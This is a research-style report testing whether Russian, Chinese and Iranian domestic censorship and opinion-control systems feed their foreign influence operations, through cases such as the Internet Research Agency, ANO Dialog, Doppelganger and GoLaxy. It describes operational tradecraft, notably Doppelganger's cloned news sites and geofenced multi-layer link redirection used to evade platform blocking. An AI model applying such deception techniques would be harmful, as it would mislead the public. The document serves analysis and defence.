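# From domestic control to foreign influence operations: evidence from Russia, China and Iran

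## What the claim says and how to test it

Russia, China and Iran each use police units, propaganda offices and private contractors to monitor what their citizens write online and steer what they read. These groups use software and databases made for the purpose. All three states also run covert campaigns aimed at readers in other countries. The claim is that these campaigns reuse staff, software, data or methods that the state first developed to control its own population. If that is right, what a government does to its own citizens now is a fair guide to what it will try abroad, and sanctions or export controls that weaken its domestic control should also weaken its foreign campaigns.

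The claim takes several forms. Sanovich (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in Russia*, traced Russia's trolls and bots to the country's own online politics of the 2000s. US defence analysts had instead concluded from a 2013 article by the chief of the Russian General Staff that these tools belonged to a secret military strategy. For China, Ohlberg (2026), in the German Marshall Fund paper *Outsourcing Influence*, describes an industry that began by managing opinion at home and now extends to Western social media. The shortest version is the heading "Digital repression, exported" in OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*.

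Sanovich and Ohlberg both describe domestic tools that came to be used abroad, but only the Chinese tools were part of a system of control from the start. The Russian tools came from an open blogosphere and a commercial spam industry, the part of Russian life that the state controlled least. The firms Ohlberg studied exist because the Chinese Communist Party wanted more control than its own offices could deliver.

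### The terms

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Definitions differ on whether concealment or falsehood is required. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, counts any effort to influence public debate or decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats concealment as typical but not essential. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, borrows a definition of information manipulation that requires false or consciously distorted content. Falsehood is a poor requirement for testing this claim, because fake accounts that post true stories still hide who is speaking.

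The definition does not require the target to be foreign. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that some campaigns are domestic, although recent research has mostly focused on foreign ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) traced how naturalisation and declared allegiance have made the category "foreign" more fluid. Exiles are especially hard to classify. A Chinese dissident in Vancouver, for example, lives abroad but is a domestic problem for the police in China. Classifying campaigns by where the target lives is more workable than classifying them by the target's citizenship, and it makes campaigns against exiles foreign. These still deserve separate treatment from campaigns aimed at foreign publics, because reuse against exiles is much easier to believe when the targets, the police and the files can all be the same as at home.

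Transnational repression is a state's surveillance, harassment or coercion of its critics who live abroad. It overlaps with influence operations when the harassment comes from fake accounts, but not when an officer phones a critic's mother.

Public opinion monitoring (*yuqing*) is the Chinese practice and industry of tracking online sentiment for officials and helping them respond to it. The response often means sending commenters to flood a discussion, so firms that sell monitoring often sell this service too. Much of this work serves "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

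A digital ID is a state-run electronic identity that links a person to accounts, services and records. It matters here as a possible source of data, since it can tie a pseudonym to a real name and, through the name, to family at home. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or oversight. For example, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to engineer a phone-interception platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the design work but did not affect the platform, which ran on local models on the customer's own premises.

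### Two meanings of "export"

A state can export a system of control by using it against foreigners, or a state or firm can export one by selling it to another government, which then uses it on its own people. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet-filtering systems to other governments, does the second. Its contracts are not evidence that anyone in Beijing is deceiving voters in Europe.

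Writers easily confuse the two meanings, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because sales are common and fairly well documented. Only evidence of use against foreigners tests the claim. Export controls fit neither meaning, because they restrict what other countries ship to Russia, China or Iran.

### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means the reuse abroad of something first developed for control at home. That something can be any of four things.

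- **Staff and command.** Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers a ChatGPT user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who edited status reports on covert operations against domestic and foreign adversaries alike.
- **Software.** GoLaxy, a Beijing company that Ohlberg found marketing an opinion-monitoring system to officials as early as 2009, appears in leaked files as a developer of AI-driven fake accounts for Western platforms.
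- **Data.** Two Iranian security units fed a case-management system called Arman, whose files hold a person's national ID, beliefs and criminal record, and Anthropic found that one of them also picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
- **Methods.** A propaganda office in Mashhad ran a content factory, Manjanegh ("Catapult"), that reissued Iranian security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to them, and Anthropic saw the same group of Iranian operations turn official bulletins into posts in Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English.

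The data example is the weakest of these. Anthropic did not report anyone using an Arman file against an exile.

### Four questions and three grades

Testing whether the domestic use came first requires dates for both uses, and these are hard to establish. Nimmo points out that investigators very rarely catch an operation at its start, so the earliest foreign post found shows only that the operation had begun by then. The two uses may also have started at the same time. Hanhijärvi explains that the Chinese military's "Three Warfares" concept, which dates from 2003, aims to shape opinion inside and outside China together. A unit set up to do both jobs from the start has not transferred anything from domestic to foreign use.

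Testing the claim requires identifying exactly what the state reused. Spamouflage, a network of thousands of fake accounts that has pushed pro-Beijing content since 2017, operates under the guidance of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to Hanhijärvi. That ministry also runs the country's police. This is a good reason to look for a shared officer, program or file, but until someone finds one, the evidence establishes only that the same ministry oversees both.

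Reusing domestic methods may not make a foreign operation more effective, though one would expect practice to help. Ohlberg thinks that design assumptions shaped by Chinese domestic priorities may limit the products abroad, and censorship, which is central to control at home, is generally unavailable on foreign platforms. Sanovich similarly suggested that Russian television's foreign audience stayed small because its executives had learned to broadcast news without competition. Most content from the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted drew little or no authentic engagement. The material reached the most people when state media carried it, which does not require surveillance software.

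SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a demanding standard for influence, defining it as a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened without the intervention. The same reasoning applies to whether the operation would have existed at all. If a state could have bought the capability elsewhere, its domestic system explains rather little. States plainly could have done so, since Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and found no evidence of government direction. Repressing exiles does not require modern software either. The Loop's *How dictatorships manage their image* draws on a database of authoritarian states threatening or repressing their citizens abroad that begins in 1991.

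Each answer can receive one of three grades. *Shown* means that direct evidence settles the question. For reuse, such evidence could be an internal document, a payment record or an operator's own logs, provided it identifies what was reused and shows that it was used in both the domestic and the foreign work. *Likely* means that indirect evidence from more than one source supports the same conclusion and no other explanation fits as well. *Not shown* means that the evidence meets neither standard, though the claim may still be true. This grade includes cases where the only evidence is that the domestic and foreign work look alike or are controlled by the same body.

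Each grade applies to a single question, not to a whole case. In the Arman case, the unit's own sessions with Claude show that it both selected the 39 accounts and built a front end for the domestic case system, so the overlap of staff is established. The evidence does not show that Arman's data was reused against people abroad. It also does not show that any of this made Iranian influence operations more effective, and watching an account is only a preliminary to influencing anyone.

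### What the sources can prove

Leaked documents are the best evidence of what an organisation planned and sold. They sometimes include details a company would leave out of its brochures, such as GoLaxy's difficulty in creating fake Facebook personas. They are poor evidence that a campaign ran, because a slide deck describes a product, vendors oversell, and whoever leaked the files chose which ones to leak.

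Threat reports from AI companies have a different strength, because these companies may see an operation being planned and drafted, while a social media platform usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. Operators sometimes reveal their own methods. Those described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they hid themselves. But staff write work reports to please a supervisor, so the reports may exaggerate. Anthropic likewise noted that it could not verify the figures, in the millions, on a Turkish firm's dashboard for a network of fake accounts.

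Anthropic also cannot see what happens after an operation goes live. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators matched ChatGPT output word for word to posts on X and Telegram but still could not confirm how the text got there. A company sees only its own users, so it misses any unit that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. And Anthropic published the most notable cases it had found, not typical ones, so the number of cases is a bad measure of how common transfer is.

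Anthropic had low confidence that one operator targeting Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and medium confidence that a government contractor ran a public opinion monitoring operation. Those levels concern who the operator was, and even high confidence about that would leave open whether anything moved from domestic to foreign use. The better reports acknowledge weak links. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes two China-linked operations that made similar attacks on the Philippine president, but calls the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

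Indictments can reveal more, because prosecutors can compel banks and email providers to hand over records. The 2018 US indictment of Russian military intelligence officers, on which Nimmo draws, includes a private message in which WikiLeaks offered to host stolen emails. But an indictment is only an accusation, and defendants in Moscow, Beijing or Tehran rarely stand trial, so defence lawyers seldom test the evidence. Prosecutors also seldom need to show where a troll learned the job in order to prove a crime.

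Sanctions notices contain less evidence. A government can designate a person or body as a sanctions target based on classified intelligence, without first proving its case in court. The notices are useful for company names, dates and the official view of who commands whom. When the US Treasury designated ANO Dialog, a Russian non-profit that manages political messaging at home, the public learned what Washington had concluded but little about why. Comparing cases is the only way to test whether an operation would have happened anyway, because none of these four kinds of source helps much with that question.

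### The Breakout Scale

To judge whether an operation worked, most investigators use the Breakout Scale, which rates in six steps how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Nimmo designed it in 2020 and has since co-written threat reports at OpenAI. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* covers it alongside alternatives such as the Impact-Risk Index. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Nimmo's scale, so their ratings are roughly comparable.

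The scale measures spread because persuasion is too hard to observe while an operation is running. Outsiders rarely know what the operators wanted, and many other things affect opinion at the same time. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a troll company in St Petersburg, covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered this a success, but later concluded that nobody could tell whether it had succeeded without knowing its aim.

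The analyst looks for the insertion point, where the operators first plant a message, and the breakout moments, when real users or outlets carry it to a new community. The examples are Nimmo's.

| Category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | Iranian Facebook activity on Scotland's 2014 independence referendum |
| 2 | Spread on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | Spamouflage, as of 2020 |
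| 3 | Several platforms, with spread on several | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syrian rescue workers |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic National Committee emails |

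An operation's rating applies to one point in time and can change. The Internet Research Agency had little organic spread in September 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016 and was back to a single platform by October 2019.

A rating also doesn't measure audience size. An operation defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina typically got single-digit engagement on its Facebook posts, yet OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4 because some Argentinian news sites ran its articles. OpenAI gave a lower rating, the top of Category 3, to content made for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Raw totals can also mislead. The Internet Research Agency posted over nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017, but more of them were in Russian than in English, so the total is weak evidence of its effect on Americans.

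The scale is a poor fit for operations that do not need wide exposure, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues, and campaigns against exiles and dissidents often do not need it. In one case in Anthropic's report, people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations in his name with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2.

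## Russia's troll factory and the Kremlin's domestic contractors

The Internet Research Agency did its best-known work before generative AI, when a covert operation needed hundreds of employees, any of whom could leak information. Reporters got inside the company's offices, US prosecutors learned its budget, and social media platforms handed over its posts, so outsiders can say with some confidence when it moved from targeting Russian readers to targeting American ones.

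### The troll factory's two audiences

*The Russians Who Exposed Russia's Trolls*, by DFRLab, a digital research group at the Atlantic Council, collects early reporting by Russian journalists. In the late summer of 2013, Natalya Lvova answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" and found a team whose members each wrote about 100 political comments a day. Her guide said the team had spent the previous day supporting Sergei Sobyanin, who was running for re-election as mayor of Moscow, and was now attacking his rival Alexei Navalny, the anti-corruption campaigner. Two reporters then got in by posing as applicants and found separate departments for bloggers, commentators, social media specialists and search-engine optimisation. They also found screenshots of an attack on the Russian edition of *Forbes* in May 2013, two months before the company registered on 26 July.

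Some of the comments on those screens, written in Russian for Russian readers, claimed that Americans were greedy and American films had no soul.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the company had by April 2014 set up a department, at times called the "translator project", to target Americans on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. That June, two employees visited nine U.S. states to gather intelligence. By July 2016 more than 80 people worked on the project. DFRLab puts the company's whole workforce at 800 to 900, so roughly nine in ten employees did other work, mostly in Russian.

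Twitter's records date the Russian work earlier still, to 2009. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, in *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, analysed data that the platforms had given to the US Senate, and found that the company's accounts began posting on Twitter that year, in Russian, for a domestic audience. The first accounts writing in English for Americans started in 2013 and posted little until the end of 2014, when output rose steeply and then spread to YouTube, Instagram and lastly Facebook. The 2009 date is uncertain because the company did not register until 2013, Twitter did not make clear how it had identified the accounts, and operators can take over old ones. Howard and colleagues found accounts that had switched from Indonesian to English. The order of the audiences, Russians first and then Americans, still looks secure because the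 reporters who got inside the company in 2013 saw the same thing.

Judging by the employment dates in the indictment, the company seems to have put existing managers in charge of newly hired writers when it turned to foreign operations. Aleksandra Krylova, the third-ranking manager, had joined by September 2013, and Mikhail Burchik, the second-ranking, by October. Maria and Robert Bovda, who became head and deputy head of the translator project, had joined by November. The employees whom prosecutors accuse of writing as Americans appear from June 2014 onwards. But prosecutors give only the date by which each person had joined, so some writers may have been there longer, and they do not say what the Bovdas did before the project began.

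Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large government contracts, funded the company's work on both Russian and foreign audiences. The money came through his Concord firms as part of what Concord called Project Lakhta. In a separate complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice listed the project's targets as people in Russia, the United States, the European Union and Ukraine, among others. The budget the company submitted for September 2016 exceeded 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million). That budget covered more than interference in the American election, since an unknown part of it paid for work on Russians.

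Staff could also change subject overnight. After the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered in February 2015, employees who normally attacked Ukraine switched to writing that the opposition had killed him. Early that year an insider leaked the written assignments, or "technical tasks", that set out what each team should argue. Most concerned Russian politics, but some pages covered United States issues, including mass shootings, police violence, the Obamacare health law and government surveillance. Lyudmila Savchuk, who spent two months undercover at the company in late 2014, described colleagues who ran fake Ukrainian news sites, and she knew of others who posted in English.

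### Sanovich's explanation and the evidence against it

Sanovich's paper explains why Russia had commenters for hire. The Kremlin took over national television in the early 2000s but left the internet alone, and educated Russians moved their political arguments to blogs, mainly on LiveJournal. Dmitry Medvedev, who became president in 2008, saw blog readers as a base for his re-election and started a video blog. Russia's first known large deployment of pro-government trolls and bots supported that effort. The trolls came mostly from pro-Kremlin youth movements, which had been built to oppose street revolutions, and they posted distracting comments on opposition blogs. Reposting by hand wasted their time, so the organisers borrowed automation from Russia's spam and search-optimisation trade.

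Putin's return to the presidency in 2012, amid the largest protests in two decades, changed the Kremlin's aim online. Engaging the opposition's readers had failed, and the Kremlin now sought to drown them out. The authorities could force Russian platforms to censor but not American ones. In December 2014 they asked Vkontakte, the main Russian social network, and Facebook to block pages for a rally in support of Navalny. Vkontakte blocked the page and every copy. Facebook blocked one page inside Russia and, after an outcry in the Western press, refused to block new copies. On platforms that the state could not coerce and was unwilling to ban, it turned to bots to flood the opposition's hashtags with gibberish.

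If Sanovich is right that these tools filled a gap in domestic control, that would explain why they also work abroad. Russian officials cannot censor Facebook in either Moscow or Ohio, so a method for coping with that works in both places.

Sanovich extends the argument to hacking. A hacker who went by Torquemada Hell spent years breaking into the email of prominent Russian bloggers, and trolls then spread what he found. Sanovich remarks that if the Russian government did hack the Democratic National Committee, nobody needed extra training to make use of the emails.

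The quantitative evidence for all this is limited. Sanovich and two colleagues collected more than 14 million tweets about Russian politics from February 2014 to December 2015. About 45 percent of the accounts with more than ten tweets were bots. Many of the bots active during the conflict in Ukraine had existed for years, and Sanovich thought it likely that their owners had first used them in domestic politics. But he had no tweets from those earlier years, and the owners might just as well have used the bots for advertising.

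Later work by the same group confirmed that bots were used domestically, but did not settle whether domestic operations came before foreign ones. *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) found that pro-government bots on Russian Twitter between 2014 and 2018 reacted more strongly to the opposition's online activity than to its street protests. The foreign campaigns were already running by then. The study also does not establish who owned the bots. Businessmen and politicians can run them to show loyalty, and regional officials can run them to inflate their own numbers. Bots made up between 13 and 63 percent of the followers of most regional governors on Instagram. Much of this activity may have come from people trying to advance their careers, without orders from the Kremlin.

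The evidence that fits Sanovich's argument least well comes from the troll factory's Russian-language output. Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka (2020), in *Russian trolls speaking Russian*, studied 4.86 million Russian-language tweets from 1,551 of its accounts, 97 percent of them from 2014 to 2017. They looked for hashtags that the trolls used more than 500 times, nearly always within a single month, and identified 163 campaigns. Of these, 48 praised Russia and Putin, 43 attacked Ukraine, and 15 attacked the United States and President Obama. Only six criticised events or people inside Russia. The busiest two days came after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, when the trolls posted 66,000 tweets with hashtags blaming Kyiv.

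On Twitter, the trolls' Russian-language and English-language work grew in the same two years, and even the Russian work was largely about foreigners. This does not fit the account in which trolls spent years on the opposition and then turned outward. But a tweet in Russian about Obama's coffee cup is still aimed at Russians. The intended audience of tweets about MH17 is less clear, because many Ukrainians read Russian. The Twitter data also leave out most of the activity the reporters saw in 2013, which was on LiveJournal, city forums and newspaper comment pages.

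RT, the state broadcaster for foreign audiences, began in 2005, and its chief editor, Margarita Simonyan, told the newspaper *Kommersant* in 2012 that RT had waged an information war against the West during the 2008 war in Georgia. The wish to influence foreigners therefore did not grow out of the fight with Russian bloggers. Howard and colleagues point out that the troll factory's American campaign, which ran false organisations on every platform at once, followed ordinary digital marketing practice. Hired commenters and bots were first used in domestic politics, which seems to have given the troll factory organisation and practice, while most of its techniques came from commercial marketing.

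### ANO Dialog at home and abroad

ANO Dialog fits this report's claim more closely because it began as an instrument of government. (ANO is the Russian abbreviation for "autonomous non-profit organisation".) Moscow's city government founded it in 2019, and OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions listings, names the city's information technology department as its creator. The Bell's *How the Kremlin's internet propaganda HQ operates* describes the original idea as a "two-way connection with citizens". Staff watched social media for signs of anger and flagged them. On Putin's instructions, Dialog then set up Centres of Regional Management across the country to do the same. The Chinese industry calls similar work public opinion monitoring.

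The work soon included persuasion. According to Meduza's *Russia's sprawling wartime fake news machine* (2023), an investigation by the exiled Russian outlet and two partners, Dialog and its subsidiary Dialog Regions became a crucial part of the campaign to amend the constitution so that Putin could run again. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they used popular Telegram channels and more than 100,000 social media pages to spread invented stories discrediting Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) reported that Dialog Regions also oversees posts on the official pages of governors, ministries, schools and kindergartens, and recruits teachers to write them. The Ministry of Digital Development gave Dialog 6.5 billion roubles (€67 million) in 2022, and the state planned to give Dialog Regions 24 billion roubles by 2024.

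The U.S. Treasury Department described Dialog's foreign work in *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response*, its September 2024 notice explaining Dialog's designation. In July 2022, Dialog and its director general, Vladimir Tabak, worked for the Russian government on fake posts, including counterfeit documents, for two outlets, Reliable Recent News (RRN) and War on Fakes. A Dialog adviser bought RRN a new web domain so that its address would no longer point to Russia, and Tabak helped arrange payment for a translator. In May 2024, Tabak and several Dialog Regions officials coordinated with the government on bot accounts that would mislead Americans about where to vote.

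That last project involved Dialog's regional arm, whose work was the most domestic. Meduza's *We thought we'd return the favor* (2024) describes a document in which Andrey Tsepelev, its deputy head, proposed a system for managing internet operations in election headquarters. The same office was therefore handling elections at home and an election abroad. Nobody has shown that the system served both purposes, and Tsepelev did not answer Meduza's questions about how it worked.

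Its use of AI also differs at home and abroad. At home, Dialog Regions presents itself as a detector of fakes. *Опыт противодействия АНО "Диалог Регионы" генеративному контенту* (2026), its slide deck on countering AI-generated content, reports that it found 24 deepfakes on the Russian internet in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025. According to the Treasury, Dialog staff were drawing up a list of American, British and other public figures in late 2023 as possible subjects for deepfakes. Experience in detecting deepfakes would in principle help someone make them, but the Treasury did not claim that the same people or tools did both jobs.

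Fact-checking has moved more visibly from domestic control to foreign influence. Dialog Regions counted 1.5 million "fakes" on the Russian internet in 2021, before the invasion, and 10 million in 2022. War on Fakes then imitated a fact-checking site to dispute reports of the war. *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, published by the European disinformation research network EDMO, describes a further step, the Global Fact-Checking Network. Dialog and the state news agency TASS promote the network as a rival to the existing international associations.

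Occupied Ukraine is a borderline case between domestic and foreign operations. *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*, a UK government policy paper updated in May 2026, describes Kremlin payments to Dialog for content centres there and Dialog's support for what the paper calls sham regional elections. The audience lives in Ukraine, so the work is foreign by the test of residence. In practice, Russia was extending its domestic system, with the same kind of offices and election work, to people its army already controlled. This is the most direct transfer of domestic methods abroad in the Russian record, but it tells us little about what Dialog could do in a country Russia does not occupy.

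The public evidence on Dialog's role in Armenia concerns plans. The UK government found that Dialog had coordinated with Russian intelligence on ways to interfere in Armenian domestic politics. Its sanctions announcement, *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions*, refers to recent attempts to interfere in Armenia's upcoming elections but does not specify Dialog's role in them.

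An organisation that worked in Russian for Russian officials also had to find people for its foreign work. The payment for the translator hints at this, as does the account of an anonymous insider in Explainer's *The Return of the "Doppelganger"*. He was a graduate of Moscow's diplomatic university who joined a team under Kremlin supervision in 2023 after a classmate told him about well-paid writing work. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but such recruitment would make sense if teachers and municipal press officers could not write for a German audience.

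### Doppelganger, from the order to the click

RRN and War on Fakes were part of Doppelganger, an operation named for its signature tactic of cloning news sites. Two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, ran most of it. The UK government's *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors* lists both, along with Dialog, as PR agencies.

It has not been established what Structura and SDA did in Russian politics before 2022. *Doppelgänger* (Chawryło, 2024) summarises the long FBI agent's testimony that accompanied the US case, which covers events only from 2022. It calls Structura a domestic technology company and describes both founders, Nikolai Tupikin of Structura and Ilya Gambashidze of SDA, as entrepreneurs with Kremlin links. The British policy paper describes SDA only in terms of its foreign campaigns. A Russian PR agency with access to the Kremlin quite possibly had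 domestic political clients, but that possibility can't be used to grade the evidence for transfer from domestic to foreign operations.

The operation itself is far better documented. It began with proposals. *Inside Doppelganger*, an investigation by Bernhard, Hock and Thust for the German outlet Correctiv, describes SDA staff drafting strategies in summer 2022 for spreading content without leaving a trail, such as using short-lived social media accounts. The papers, which a Western intelligence service passed to the *Washington Post*, run from May 2022 to August 2023 and apparently reached the Kremlin. Officials answered with instructions, and the companies reported back. The Treasury describes a meeting planned for autumn 2022, with senior officials and probably Tabak present, to discuss the operation's presumed success and give guidance on future projects.

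About 60 sites followed, by Chawryło's account. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), a running archive by the group that first exposed the operation, lists clones of the websites of *Le Monde*, the *Guardian*, *Der Spiegel*, the Italian agency Ansa, Fox News, the French foreign ministry, the German interior ministry and NATO. Their addresses copied the originals except for the ending, such as .ltd instead of .de. The articles, often in poor language, attacked Ukraine and the cost of supporting it, and rarely mentioned Russia.

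The operators spread the links through fake accounts. One early set of Facebook profiles, all with the first name Odette and claiming to work at Netflix, posted in the comment sections of established German pages. On X, networks of accounts posted the links and added them to replies. The operators also bought advertisements through thousands of Facebook pages, using each page for only one advertisement.

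Platforms quickly block links to fake news sites, so the operators hid where their links led. Bernhard and colleagues followed one case from June 2024, when hundreds of accounts on X shared a fake *Spiegel* article claiming that Germany had frozen pensions to pay for Ukrainian weapons. The visible link led to one of thousands of disposable domains with meaningless names. That domain forwarded the reader to a second set, with about a tenth as many domains, which forwarded to one of four domains on servers in Finland. Software there checked the reader's location and sent people in Germany to the fake *Spiegel*, on a server in Malaysia, and everyone else to a random website. This made the fake hard to find from outside Germany.

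Staff coordinated the work through chat groups on Vkontakte, which came to light because somebody uploaded a full screenshot into a Facebook advertisement by mistake. The groups used a beer mug as the symbol for Germany, a pizza for Italy and a Statue of Liberty for the United States. According to Structura's internal papers, the team reported performance figures every week for Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok.

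Nearly all the technology in this chain was commercially available, and none of it resembled a tool for controlling Russians. The four Finnish domains ran Keitaro, software from an Estonian company. The servers belonged to a subsidiary of Hetzner, a large German host, and traffic passed through a data centre near Frankfurt. Aeza, a St Petersburg host, and small London companies supplied the disposable domains. Analysts at Spamhaus, which tracks malicious activity online, told Correctiv that phishing gangs use the same layered redirection.

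### The common master

Chawryło's summary identifies the Presidential Administration, the president's executive office, as the head of the operation, and names its deputy head, Sergei Kiriyenko, in particular. Kiriyenko's staff run domestic politics, including elections. The UK government similarly concluded that the Presidential Administration tasks Dialog and almost certainly tasked SDA's campaigns.

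People move between jobs within this system. Alexei Goreslavsky oversaw the Russian internet for the Presidential Administration, headed Dialog from its start, and left after two years for the Internet Development Institute. Tabak held several posts in the Presidential Administration, became Goreslavsky's deputy at Dialog in 2019, and later succeeded him. According to The Bell, Tabak's career began to rise when Kiriyenko was in charge. Both men built their careers in domestic work, though Tabak's eventually included foreign operations.

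According to Meduza (2024), which worked from leaked documents on the Kremlin's non-profits, the Internet Development Institute funds Russian films and television series, often with a pro-government slant. The UK government says the institute also funds video games, was created by the Presidential Administration and has hundreds of millions of pounds in state money. The Expert Institute for Social Research is a think tank for the Presidential Administration, although leading universities nominally run it. British officials accuse it of helping to entrench Russian rule in occupied Ukraine and of devising false narratives to justify the invasion. Another non-profit in the leaked documents runs competitions for students and aimed to reach about 20 percent of people aged 14 to 25 in the occupied territories between 2023 and 2025.

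The two institutes answer to the same authority as Dialog and SDA, but the British account contains no claim that either of them runs fake accounts in Berlin or Paris.

The Kremlin may not have coordinated every pro-Russian operation. EU DisinfoLab found no verifiable evidence that Doppelganger and the operations that overlap with it, such as networks that share its fake accounts, are centrally controlled, and it advises caution about reports that assume they are. This is compatible with the US account, which concerns SDA, Structura and Dialog.

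### What moved abroad

The evidence supports different grades for different kinds of transfer.

| What moved | Internet Research Agency | ANO Dialog | SDA and Structura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and command | Shown | Likely | Not shown |
| Software | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Data | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Methods | Shown | Likely | Not shown |

The troll factory's grade for staff is based on evidence of shared managers, premises and funding. Reporters saw the company doing Russian political work in 2013, and prosecutors traced its American department to the same managers and funder. Former employees described both kinds of work in the same building. The grade for methods is based on the same witnesses' accounts. Russian commenters worked under invented names, with quotas and written assignments. The American "specialists" also used invented names, worked in shifts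 set to US time zones and had a list of US holidays.

Dialog gets a grade below "shown" because the case that it worked on both domestic and foreign audiences relies heavily on government findings whose evidence is mostly secret. No public document or log identifies a particular person or team that worked on both. Still, several governments agree, Russian journalists independently established the domestic work, and Tabak's double role is hard to explain any other way.

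SDA fails the staff test for a different reason. Its only documented link to domestic politics is that Kiriyenko's office commissioned its work, and having the same overseer as domestic operations does not count as sharing their staff. Without a record of SDA's work for Russian clients, it may have been a contractor that the Kremlin hired only for foreign operations.

Command and some managers moved from domestic to foreign operations, but there is no sign that software did. In Doppelganger's case, there is also evidence that commercial tools were used instead. The evidence on the troll factory is less clear. Vesselkov and colleagues found regular time patterns in its Russian tweets that suggest automated posting, and the same tools may have served the English accounts, but nobody has traced them. Evidence of transfer is scarcest for data. The files that a Russian agency holds on Russians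 would be useful abroad only for campaigns against exiles.

Without Dialog, the Kremlin could still have rented servers, bought Keitaro and paid for advertisements. Officials who were used to commissioning online campaigns from contractors and judging them by weekly figures would have been harder to replace. People carried that habit with them. EU DisinfoLab notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook, traced a later network to individuals formerly associated with operations that included the Internet Research Agency. The network claimed to work for Russian intelligence.

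### Reach

The troll factory's posts aimed at Americans spread widely. Between 2015 and 2017, users shared its Facebook posts almost 31 million times and liked them almost 39 million times, and its Instagram posts drew about 185 million likes. Howard and colleagues found that the top 20 of its 81 Facebook pages received 99 percent of the engagement. Facebook shares rose from 12.9 million in 2016 to 16.7 million in 2017, the year after the US presidential election. Their summary refers to over 30 million users, but the Facebook data do not separate people from actions, so someone who shared many posts is counted many times. The figures also do not measure whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

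Meta described Doppelganger as the largest Russian operation it had encountered since 2017, according to *How Russia Uses Memes, Fake News and Bots* from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The operation drew few readers for its size. Figures that Bavarian intelligence obtained from two of its servers show 828,842 clicks over 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 104 per campaign. Germany and France accounted for 30 percent each and the United States for 22 percent.

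Those numbers are minimums, since they omit the first 15 months and any other servers. But Germany, France and Ukraine each average 111 clicks per campaign, which looks more like somebody dividing up a total than a count of real readers. Some of the clicks presumably also came from researchers and automated crawlers.

Euromaidan Press' *UK sanctions Kremlin-backed Social Design Agency over Ukraine disinformation campaign* (2024) reports that British officials, when sanctioning the Social Design Agency (SDA), said its bots and fake sites received "limited engagement". A government announcing sanctions has some reason to belittle its target and some to exaggerate the threat. SDA had a clearer incentive to exaggerate its success, because it reported its own results to the people who paid it. EU DisinfoLab recommends work by the scholar Thomas Rid on how Russian propagandists benefit when Western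 coverage exaggerates their effect.

Click counts also don't measure a use that Chawryło describes. Russian media took content that the operation had spread abroad and used it at home to support the Kremlin's claims, often by citing Western reports. A fake article could therefore be useful in Russia even if hardly anyone in Germany read it.

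## GoLaxy and China's public opinion industry

In Russia, managers moved from domestic politics to foreign campaigns, but nobody has found software that was reused this way. China is a better place to look for it, because Chinese authorities buy much of their public opinion work from companies. A company that has built a monitoring program for one customer has a strong incentive to sell it to others, including those who care about readers abroad.

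### Why offices buy

An online scandal can end an official's career in China. Superiors treat a burst of complaints as a failure of government, and they reward officials who keep local problems from attracting wider attention. ChinaFile's *Message Control*, a study of about 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to August 2020, gives the example of Jiayuguan, a city in the north-western province of Gansu. In June 2017 its propaganda department issued a tender for software and an accompanying team, complaining that criticism of the city was growing daily and that staff could not keep up with the number of websites.

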